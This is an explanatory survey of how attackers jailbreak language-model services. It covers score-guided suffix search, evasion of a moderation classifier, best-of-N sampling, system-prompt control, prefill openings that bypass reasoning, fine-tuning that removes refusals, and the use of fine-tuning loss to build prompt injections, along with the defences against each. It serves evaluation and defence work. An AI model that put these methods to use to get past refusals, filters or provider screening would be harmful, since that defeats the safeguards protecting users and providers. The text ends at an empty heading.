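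The scores also let the attacker work without gradients, though gradients still helped. On Vicuna-7B, a version of the attack that tried random changes and used only the scores did about 30 percent better than the original GCG attack, which uses gradients. Part of this gain came from a more efficient search. When Hayase and colleagues added gradients back to their improved search, it needed about half as many queries as the original GCG.

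Safety classifiers can expose scores too. OpenAI's moderation service returned a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content. Hayase and colleagues searched for a short suffix that lowered the sum of the scores on 20 harmful strings, then added it to 554 others. With the suffix found after 2,000 requests, 99.2 percent of these other strings passed without a flag, compared with about 34 percent of the full set without a suffix.

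If the service had returned only flags, most small changes to the suffix would have looked identical. OpenAI has since made such scores easier to obtain. According to its *Changelog* (2026), since June 2026 developers have been able to request moderation scores for both the input and the model's reply in a single call. This helps developers decide what to show their users, but it could also help an attacker get past the moderation model and any other filter that tends to make the same mistakes.

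### What full scores leak about the model

Log probabilities also contain information about the model's weights. Just before softmax, the model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a fixed weight matrix to get one logit per token in the vocabulary. The hidden dimension h is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the Llama models that Carlini and colleagues cite, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

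Because all 32,000 logits depend on so few numbers, they can't vary freely. If h is 2, an attacker who has the full list of logits for two suitable prompts can write the list for any third prompt as a weighted sum of those two. In general, only the first h lists add something new, so counting them reveals h. Because computers round numbers, later lists still appear to add a little, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the contribution of further lists dropped sharply to almost nothing.

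They first tested this on open models whose dimensions they could check. In five of six cases, the estimate was exact or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which they found 757 instead of the official 768, and a closer look showed that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions. The same lists also reveal the final weight matrix, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then used the logit-bias method on five of its models. Finding ada's hidden dimension of 1,024 cost about $1, and recovering its final matrix cost about $4. For babbage, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, the costs were about $2 and $12. They also found the dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed these dimensions but asked them not to publish the values. They estimated that recovering the final matrices of these two models would cost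 about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

The final matrix is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers. They suggested that it might improve other attacks but did not test this. The demonstrated use of scores in jailbreaks so far is to help the attacker choose between prompts.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers could keep selling scores but make this theft harder by refusing calls that combine scores with a logit bias, adding noise to the logits, or limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt. Each option has a drawback. Developers use the bias to keep output within a fixed format, noise makes the scores less useful to honest customers, and a limit per prompt would require the provider to track everyone's queries.

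### Which services return scores in late 2026

OpenAI's strongest models no longer return scores. According to the company's changelog, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities or custom values for temperature and top-p. The original GPT-5 models have the same restrictions.

In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant traces the limit on log probabilities for reasoning models to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In another discussion, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the API's error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

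Scores would be harder to use on these models even if OpenAI returned them. The hidden reasoning can differ from call to call, and the log probability of the first visible token would depend on that reasoning. The attacker would have to average over many calls to estimate the token's overall probability, much like an attacker who sees only sampled text.

According to OpenAI's model guidance, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, like Astra, cannot. Switching off reasoning makes scores available on GPT-5.4, but it may not do so on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so an evaluator would have to request scores from each model and record the result.

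This check is worthwhile even when the documentation lists the feature. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report that GPT-5.1 returned scores for several tokens per position, but the same request to GPT-5.2 caused a server error. One of them found that GPT-5.4 first failed in the same way and later returned 20 scores. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer received scores for ordinary replies from GPT-5.1 but an empty list when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. Older models without reasoning seem more dependable. A participant in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that a request for 20 scores worked on GPT-4.1 nano.

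Other providers have also restricted scores. Anthropic did not offer log probabilities for its Claude models when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked them in 2024. A developer reports in *Get logprobs at output token level* that Google's API rejected requests for scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model still sees every score, and some fine-tuning services return loss values from which a customer can infer related information. An attack that needs top-k scores may therefore be impossible to run directly on GPT-6 Astra but easy to develop on a downloaded model and then try on Astra as a transfer attack.

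## What the attacker can set: sampling, the system prompt and the start of the reply

Hiding token scores makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change to the prompt helped, but the attacker can still make changes, and many services let callers set more than the user's message. Sampling settings change how the service draws the next token from the model's probabilities, without altering the input tokens. The system prompt comes before the user's message, and developers train models to give it more authority. Prefill is text the caller places after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model's reply would normally begin.

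### Temperature and repeated tries

A model that refuses a request every time at temperature zero may still assign a small probability to answering it. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or an answer, and the refusal's logit is higher by 7. Sampling divides this gap by the temperature, so the temperature has a large effect on how often the answer appears.

| Temperature | Probability of opening with an answer | Tries for an even chance of seeing one |
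|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.00008% | About 830,000 |
| 1 | 0.09% | About 760 |
| 2 | 2.9% | About 23 |

A higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more common in the rest of the reply, so the answer may be less coherent. An attacker can instead leave the temperature alone and repeat the request more times. This requires a larger query budget but no control over the settings, so a chat-app user could do it by hand.

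Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, attacked models by sampling replies while varying the temperature, top-p and top-k, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, reran the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. Under the attack, the model gave harmful answers to 54.9 percent of one set of requests and 84.3 percent of another. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to at most 1.5 percent of the first set. Because the attack both varies the settings and takes many samples, these figures don't show how much each contributed.

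Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did more to separate the two in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes small random changes to the characters in a request, sends each version to the model, and stops when a judge marks a reply as harmful. As a baseline, they sent the requests unchanged. The table gives their results for Gemini 1.5 Pro on 159 harmful requests. The rates marked "about" follow from ratios and differences they report.

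| What the attacker sent for each request | Temperature | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The unchanged request, once | 1 | 0% |
| The unchanged request, 500 times | 1 | About 7% |
| 500 altered versions | 1 | 24% |
| 10,000 altered versions | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 altered versions | 0 | About 22% |

Repeating a request unchanged produced harmful replies that a single try had missed, and altering its text produced many more. At temperature zero, repetition gained almost nothing, but altered requests still often worked. On Claude 3 Opus, temperature zero lowered their success rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A provider that fixed the temperature at zero would therefore block repetition much better than it would block altered requests.

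With 10,000 altered versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 78 percent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of these successes were hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again at temperature 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply 46 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 15 percent of the time.

They describe the attack as black-box, and it uses only text feedback. But they switched off an optional safety filter in Google's API, and for Cygnet, a hardened model from the security company Gray Swan, they adjusted the system prompt to reach a 67 percent success rate. Someone using a chat app normally can't turn off such a filter or change the system prompt.

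Few evaluators can run 10,000 tries per request, so they may want to predict the result from fewer. The average success rate of a single try is a poor guide because some requests succeed far more often than others. Suppose a third of the requests succeed on 10 percent of tries, a third on 0.1 percent, and a third on 0.001 percent, for an average of 3.4 percent. If every request had this average rate, 97 percent would succeed within 100 tries. In the mixed set, only 37 percent succeed within 100 tries and 70 percent within 10,000.

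Hughes and colleagues described this slow growth with a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Fits to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported a faster rise at large N, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets. Forecasts far beyond the measured range are therefore uncertain.

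Working out the success rate for a smaller budget is easier. If an evaluator has stored M tries at a request, of which k succeeded, the probability that N of them chosen at random include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N tries from M. With 2 successes in 100 tries, an attacker limited to 10 tries would succeed 19 percent of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this formula, warns that the result describes a real attacker only if the tries are genuinely different. An evaluator who sends identical text to a model at temperature zero may have recorded the same attempt 100 times.

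Newer tests also get harmful replies just by repeating requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests at the default temperature of Ollama, a program that runs open models on the user's own computer. A check for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100 percent, a judge based on the Qwen3 model put it at 50 percent, and an informal manual review put it at 42 percent. The paper does not determine how many of the extra successes were incoherent replies that the judge had accepted.

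As a baseline for the main experiment in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) sent each unchanged request 115 times at default settings. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83 percent of the requests, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently. An evaluation that sends each request once can miss most of this difference between models.

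Anthropic's newer models already reject unusual temperatures, and in August 2026 the company removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the message calls in version 1.0 of its Python library. Customers can still send the same request repeatedly at the default settings.

### Who writes the system prompt

Thousands of strangers may use a product that runs on one developer's system prompt. If any of them could cancel the prompt's rules, the developer would have little control over what the product does. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, set out a way to train models to prioritize instructions by their source. In the usual ranking, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the more trusted source. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety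 document published with the model, describes this kind of chain of command, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

A jailbreak sent as a user message can be seen as a low-ranking instruction meant to override a high-ranking instruction to be safe. An attacker who writes the system prompt avoids this conflict. They can delete the developer's safety rules and put their own instructions in a position the model has been trained to prioritize. They still have to overcome the model's refusal training and any filters the provider runs.

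Deleting the system prompt may be enough to make attacks succeed much more often. In *Is the System Message Really Important to Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024), one set of attack prompts succeeded 7 percent of the time against Llama-2-7B-chat with a long system prompt and 100 percent of the time with none. The gap probably overstates the effect, because the attack prompts appear to have been developed against models without a system prompt. The Vicuna models in the same study showed no such marked differences.

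An attacker can also choose a role that makes the model more willing to answer. Park and colleagues found that personality prompts raised some attack success rates and lowered others. They also tested prompts that people share online for everyday uses. Asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the attack success rate by 50 percentage points, while asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. An attacker who controls the system prompt can try many such roles and keep the one that works best, so an evaluator who tests only the default role may miss a large increase in the success rate.

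These results show that the content of the system prompt matters, but they don't show that the same words have more effect there than in a user message. To measure that, a researcher would have to send identical attack text in both roles. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this comparison with attacks designed for OpenAI's developer role, and reports that carefully written developer messages made jailbreaks much more successful. One of these attacks adds a developer message to an existing attack in the user's message, so either the new text or the developer role's higher rank could explain the gain.

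Zhang and colleagues also report conflicting findings on the system role. They write in one place that using it had no significant effect, and in another that their attacks transferred well to it and worked on Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. They also found that reasoning models tended to flag generic developer messages as unsafe, so a poorly chosen message could make an attack less successful. *The Self-Correction Illusion* has a better design for separating the effect of role from that of wording, because it moved identical text from one role to another.

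The advantage of writing the system prompt also depends on how well the model has learned to rank it above user messages. If users can often override the system prompt, an attacker gains less by writing it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites several evaluations of commercial models in which this ranking proved brittle, and notes that a model can give too much weight to the user's request.

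Since May 2026, Anthropic has let callers add a system message after a user's turn on Claude Opus 4.8, and it later extended this to Claude Fable 5. Since September, a trial feature has also let them add one that applies only to the current turn. An evaluation that varies only the opening system prompt does not test these options.

### Why a reply that begins in agreement tends to continue

Within the assistant's turn, nothing in the sequence of tokens shows whether the model or the caller wrote the earlier words. If x is the request and the caller has written the first k tokens of the reply, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model draws its own first token from

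P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

In ordinary text, a reply usually continues as it began, whether it started by explaining something or by declining to. The model learns this pattern in pretraining, before any refusal training.

Qi and colleagues showed how strong the pattern is by using prefill to make models safer without changing their weights. Before safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of their test requests. Starting its replies with common refusal phrases cut that rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent.

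Refusal training can therefore make a model appear safe by changing little more than the opening of its replies. The safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1 percent of its replies to the test requests with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues also compared the token probabilities of safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was much larger at the first few tokens than later. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

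Common training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once its reply has started harmfully. People who write example replies rarely start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. When developers instead reward or penalize the model's own replies, a model that nearly always starts with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes the text that would come after one.

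In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The answer's total probability would be 0, so an evaluator who sampled replies normally would never see it, but an attacker who wrote the first token would get it every time.

Real models do not reach this extreme. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to 330 requests and had Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from the first few tokens of each. They then trained a copy of the model on what they call safety recovery examples, which are replies that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The table gives the attack's success rates on the same requests before and after this training.

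| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG (guided by gradients) | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Prefilling five tokens produced most of the attack's effect, and doubling the prefill from 20 to 40 tokens made little difference. The sampling attack and GCG exploit the same weakness less directly, by making the model more likely to open with something other than its usual refusal.

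The recovery training used 256 harmful requests, mixed with harmless ones so that the model would keep its normal behaviour. The refusal came at the start of the reply in half of the draws from the harmful set, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. The model's score on a standard test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

The prefill test used the same kind of opening as the training, at lengths within the same range, so it doesn't show whether the training helps against other kinds of opening that an attacker could try. The improvement against GCG and varied sampling is stronger evidence because the recovery examples contained neither attack, but GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests.

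Later work has tried other ways to extend refusals into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, using three models. The staged schedule raised the paper's measure of how strongly the models suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of the reply from 3.3 to 9.0 on average. It also made the models more resistant to prefill.

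*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The model's internal values at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the values at the reply's last word, and the distinction grew clearer as the harmful text got longer. A provider could use this signal to stop a reply partway through, but someone running the model on their own computer could leave out the check.

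### Asking for an opening and writing it

A chat-app user can ask a model to begin its reply with particular words. This requires only text access because the request is part of the user's message, and the model can refuse it. With prefill, the attacker sets the opening words directly, and the model continues from them.

In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three approaches on 520 harmful requests: using the user's message to ask for an opening, prefilling irrelevant text, and prefilling a fixed opening that suggested agreement. In a fourth, a second language model read each failed reply and rewrote the prefill, much as PAIR rewrites the user's prompt. Another model judged the replies.

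| Target | Asked for an opening | Irrelevant prefill | Fixed prefill | Rewritten prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 6.2% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.2% | 1.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.2% | 7.9% | 91.0% | 99.2% |

The clearest comparison is between asking for an opening and the fixed prefill, since neither attack could adapt to the model's replies. On these four models, asking almost never worked, while the fixed prefill worked on 37 to 91 percent of requests. The rewritten prefill's higher rates reflect both the prefill and a search over repeated tries. Even this version stayed below 25 percent on two Claude models. Their replies often broke off after a few words, which Li and colleagues took as a sign of an external filter.

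Prefill also helped ReNeLLM, an already effective attack that rewrites a harmful request and places it in an invented scenario. Against Gemini 2.0 Pro, ReNeLLM succeeded on 72.9 percent of requests by itself and on 87.2 percent with the fixed prefill. An evaluator who tests the two separately would underestimate an attacker who can combine them.

A caller can also invent earlier assistant messages. These belong to finished turns, so the model still starts its next reply itself. Hughes and colleagues filled the conversation with 100 invented examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. On its own, this worked on only 6.3 percent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with their random changes, it reduced the number of tries needed to reach a 74 percent success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

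### Prefill on open-weight models in 2026

Most early studies of prefill covered a few models and a few openings. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models with 23 types of opening in five variants each, or 115 tries per request. Their main set had 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They counted a reply as harmful only if two judge models both rated it as substantial help. The baseline without prefill also allowed 115 tries, so the number of tries can't explain the difference between the results with and without prefill.

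On five of the six highlighted recent models, the best single type of opening succeeded on between 74 and more than 90 percent of requests. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at about 32 percent. When an attack counted as successful if any of the 115 openings worked, the success rate was close to 100 percent for nearly all models and 75 percent for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

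The success of prefill depended heavily on the choice of opening. Across the six models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6 percent of requests, agreement that named the subject of the request on 47.1 percent, and the best type of opening on 73.7 percent. Newer models apparently recover more often from a vaguely helpful start than from one that commits them to the topic. An evaluator who tries only one stock phrase could therefore conclude that a model resists prefill when it resists only that phrase.

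For reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. Several models then wrote detailed harmful content in their reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes. That is correct for an attacker who can read the reasoning, but one who sees only the final answer would have received a refusal.

On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, prefilling the reasoning worked on only 25 percent of requests. When the researchers bypassed the reasoning and wrote the start of the final answer, at least one opening worked on 99 percent or more. To do this, they had to control the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. Anyone who runs the model can set these markers, but an API that offers prefill may not expose them.

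Bypassing the reasoning also made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 96.2 percent without prefill, and almost all openings lowered it by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill written specially for GPT-OSS lowered it by only 4.8 points and succeeded on 92.2 percent of the harmful requests. The loss of accuracy may matter little to an attacker who wants facts the model has memorized, but it would matter more for a request that requires several steps of reasoning.

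Struppek and colleagues also compared prefill with editing the weights to remove a model's refusals. The edited models gave harmful answers to between 78 and 98 percent of requests, roughly the same share as prefill with all its openings. In a preliminary comparison of answer quality judged by GPT-5.2, the prefilled GPT-OSS gave the better answer in 87 percent of cases, but the edited versions of two Qwen models did so in 86 and 92 percent. GPT-5.2 judged clarity, completeness and depth, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

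### Where callers can still use prefill

When Li and colleagues chose their targets in early 2025, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had models that accepted prefill, while OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues wrote that several providers supported prefill through their APIs.

Anthropic dropped prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 and later left it out of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which return an error if a caller uses it. The release notes list no such restriction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out 12 days after Opus 4.6, so an evaluator should check each model separately. Developers who used prefill to keep replies in a fixed format can instead use structured outputs, a feature that left its trial phase a week before Opus 4.6 came out.

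Anthropic also retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own API in February 2026, so customers can no longer repeat Li and colleagues' test of that model there. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using prefill as long as they keep the files.

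## Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning access can give an attacker more control over the model and more feedback from it. A system prompt or a prefill affects only the calls that include it, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every later call to the customer's version of the model, even those with ordinary inputs. Some services also report figures from the training run, which an attacker can use to work out how likely the model was to give a particular reply.

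### What goes in and what comes back

The customer uploads example conversations, each with the reply the model should give. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 well-made ones. The customer also picks a base model and a few settings. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which covers OpenAI models sold through Microsoft's cloud, lists the number of epochs (passes through the data), the batch size (how many examples go into each update of the weights) and a multiplier for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

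Training then looks for a change to the weights that makes the wanted replies more likely. If θ stands for the original weights, Δθ for the change, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ for the system prompt, user message and wanted reply in example i, the service tries to minimize

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

This sum is the training loss. Each term is the negative log probability of a wanted reply, so the loss falls as the reply becomes more likely. In the earlier example, the refusal's logit was 7 higher than the answer's, so the answer had a probability of 0.09 percent at temperature 1, which gives a loss of 7.0. If training shifts the logits until the answer's is 2 higher than the refusal's, the answer's probability rises to 88 percent and its loss falls to 0.13.

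Many services keep the original weights fixed and train a small addition to them. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar "adapter" whose size the customer can choose.

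When training ends, the customer gets the name of a private model and calls it like any other. An example job in OpenAI's guide took about 15 minutes. OpenAI also keeps checkpoints, working copies of the model from the end of each of the last three epochs, and reports the loss and accuracy of each. The weights stay on the provider's servers throughout.

### Training away the refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own computers. They tested both on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

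Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction, including ones unlike those in the training data. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, none of them openly harmful, also made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat generally comply with harmful instructions. Ordinary public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which people use to make models more helpful, weakened the safeguards too, but by less. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may erase part of the models' safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it.

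Fine-tuning on 10 examples could undo safety training that had used thousands or millions. Ten examples can't teach a model how to carry out hundreds of different harmful requests, so the model must already have had most of the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning changed whether the model used that knowledge. If refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as the later work on shallow safety alignment found, fine-tuning may have had little to change.

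Pelrine and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on GPT-4. They summarize their result as removing core safeguards with as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones, but the two figures describe different effects. The 100 benign examples made GPT-4 more likely to comply with harmful requests in general. The 15 harmful examples, which were only part of the fine-tuning dataset, trained the model to produce misinformation about a chosen target.

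*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) tested what it described as the most powerful fine-tunable models from major companies, including GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's Vertex AI, and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock. It compared training on openly harmful data with training that makes the model more responsive to a jailbreak prompt sent later. An attacker with fine-tuning access can combine training with prompting, so an evaluator who tests each separately may underestimate their combined effect. The paper calls safeguards that withstand fine-tuning an "important and unsolved challenge".

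These tests predate customer fine-tuning of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they are only indirect evidence about those models. The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also predate much of the screening that providers now use.

### Screening the data and the finished model

A provider can check a customer's data before training, test the model afterwards, or do both. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers focus on checking the data, running classifiers over it and rejecting datasets with too much flagged content. OpenAI rejects a whole job if a single example is flagged, and its filters blocked the early attempts in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025). Pelrine and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's filter rejected openly harmful datasets.

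Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and a data filter finds little to flag in such examples. To catch this, the provider has to test the fine-tuned model. OpenAI tests in 13 categories, including hate, violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many of its replies in any category fail.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after training for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and refuses to deploy it if harmful replies are too common. Customers can't change the thresholds. They aren't charged for a job that fails because of harmful content.

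These tests cover only the behaviour that the provider thought to include. Pelrine and colleagues used 15 examples to train GPT-4 to produce targeted misinformation, and neither company's list has a category for false claims. The closest is OpenAI's "propaganda", which it defines as praise or assistance for an ideology that breaks its policies. A model could therefore pass the tests in every category and still have learned something its developer had tried to prevent.

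Both companies also tell the customer which categories a model failed in the checks. An honest customer can use this to repair the dataset, but it also gives an attacker a hard label for each category.

A strict filter can block many harmless jobs if, for example, one flag is enough to reject a job and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000, independently of the others.

| Harmless examples in the dataset | Chance of rejection, 1 false flag in 1,000 | Chance of rejection, 1 false flag in 10,000 |
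|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, customers complain that the service rejected datasets they considered clean and didn't explain what had triggered the block. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that those datasets were harmless, but even a filter with a low error rate would reject some harmless datasets.

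It is harder to establish how much harmful training gets through, because Microsoft's guide gives no error rates for either check. The published attacks show that filters stop crude attempts, but Qi and colleagues predicted in 2023 that as filters improved, attackers would keep finding new ways around them. Screening also varies between services. *Jailbreak-Tuning* reports that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock moderated fine-tuning in 2025 but that Google's Vertex AI did not. Getting a harmful dataset through Vertex AI therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's filter would have stopped it.

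### Training loss as feedback

In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used a fine-tuning service to get loss figures rather than to change the model. These figures contain information that most providers no longer return with ordinary replies.

Even an API that returns scores ordinarily gives none for a reply that the model is very unlikely to write. A fine-tuning customer supplies both the input and the desired reply, and the service reports a loss that depends on how unlikely the model was to write that reply. An attacker searching for a better prompt needs this information. In the earlier comparison of two prompts, an attacker with text-only access needed about 430,000 samples from each, but one who could see the loss could identify the better prompt by its lower value, 6.725 rather than 6.908.

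Training normally changes the model, so later loss values come from a different model than the one the attacker wants to study. If the weights barely change, however, the values stay close to the original model's. Labunets and colleagues found that the loss reported by Gemini's fine-tuning service was noisy but still good enough to guide a search. The service also shuffled the examples, so the researchers had to work out which loss value belonged to which example.

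They used the search for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that someone else's AI assistant will read. On PurpleLlama, a public benchmark, their attacks succeeded between 65 and 82 percent of the time, depending on the Gemini model. An attack counted as a success only if the model produced the output the attacker wanted and nothing else, including any warning to the user that something had tried to override its task. Nearly all the attack texts were shorter than 100 tokens.

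The victim in this attack uses a Gemini model that nobody has fine-tuned. The attacker needs fine-tuning access only to find the attack text, and then puts that text where the victim's assistant will read it. The attacks also worked fairly often on Gemini models other than the one they were developed on.

Screening the training data is a poor defence here. Labunets and colleagues report that their fine-tuning jobs looked no different from ordinary ones to the provider. They told Google about the problem in November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. It restricted the learning rate to prevent very small updates and required at least four examples in each batch, so that customers could no longer match a loss figure to a single input. The success rates apply to the service before those changes.

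Providers could go further and stop reporting loss, but honest customers use it to tell when to stop training. Microsoft advises customers to watch whether training loss and validation loss diverge, which can mean that the model is memorizing its examples. Microsoft's service reports loss for each training step, but Labunets and colleagues experimented on Gemini, so their results don't show whether an attacker could use Microsoft's figures in the same way.

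### Which model failed

Suppose a model refuses every request in a test set, and a customer then fine-tunes it on 100 examples to produce a version that answers most of those requests. An evaluator could record this as a failure of the original model, of the service, or of a different model.

Blaming the original model makes sense if its safeguards were supposed to do more than change its first few words. The harmful knowledge was in the weights before the customer fine-tuned them, and a little training was enough to expose it. Research on tamper-resistant safeguards is based on the assumption that some models can resist such training better than others. But a large network can fit almost any data, as Qi and colleagues point out, so enough training could presumably remove any refusal, and every model would then count as failing after fine-tuning. The amount of training needed to remove refusals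 is a more useful measure, since a model that loses them after 10 examples is weaker than one that keeps them through 10,000.

There is also a good case for blaming the service, because the provider decides who may train, which data to reject, how training works and whether to release the result. *Jailbreak-Tuning* warns that Gemini models behave quite differently on safety through the Gemini API and through Vertex AI, so results from one may not hold for the other. That difference comes from what the provider has built around the model. The loss attack fits this explanation best, because the weights hardly changed and Google responded by changing the interface. But harmless data can also make a model less safe, so a service that rejects every harmful example can still release a less safe model unless it tests the result.

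The remaining view is that the attacker got harmful replies from a different model. The tuned version has weights θ + Δθ and its own name, and normally only the customer who trained it can call it. Everyone else still gets the original, which refuses as before, so the earlier test result remains correct. OpenAI's advice that customers run their own evaluations of a tuned model fits this view. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor and assumes that the original safeguards still hold. On this view, the school would be relying on a test of the original model, which it no longer uses.

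This view is much less convincing when a provider uses it to dismiss a risk. The provider trained the new version, runs it on its own servers and charges for each call. With LoRA, more than 99 percent of the weights may be the provider's original ones. The tuned model's new name would also matter little to someone harmed by its output.

An attack through fine-tuning doesn't contradict a developer's claim that its standard model refuses certain requests, but it does refute a claim that customers can't use the company's service to get certain help, regardless of which weights produced the reply. In the second case, it is most useful to attribute the failure to the service, because the provider can close or restrict fine-tuning within days, while nobody yet knows how to train a model whose safeguards reliably survive fine-tuning.

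### Who can still fine-tune in late 2026

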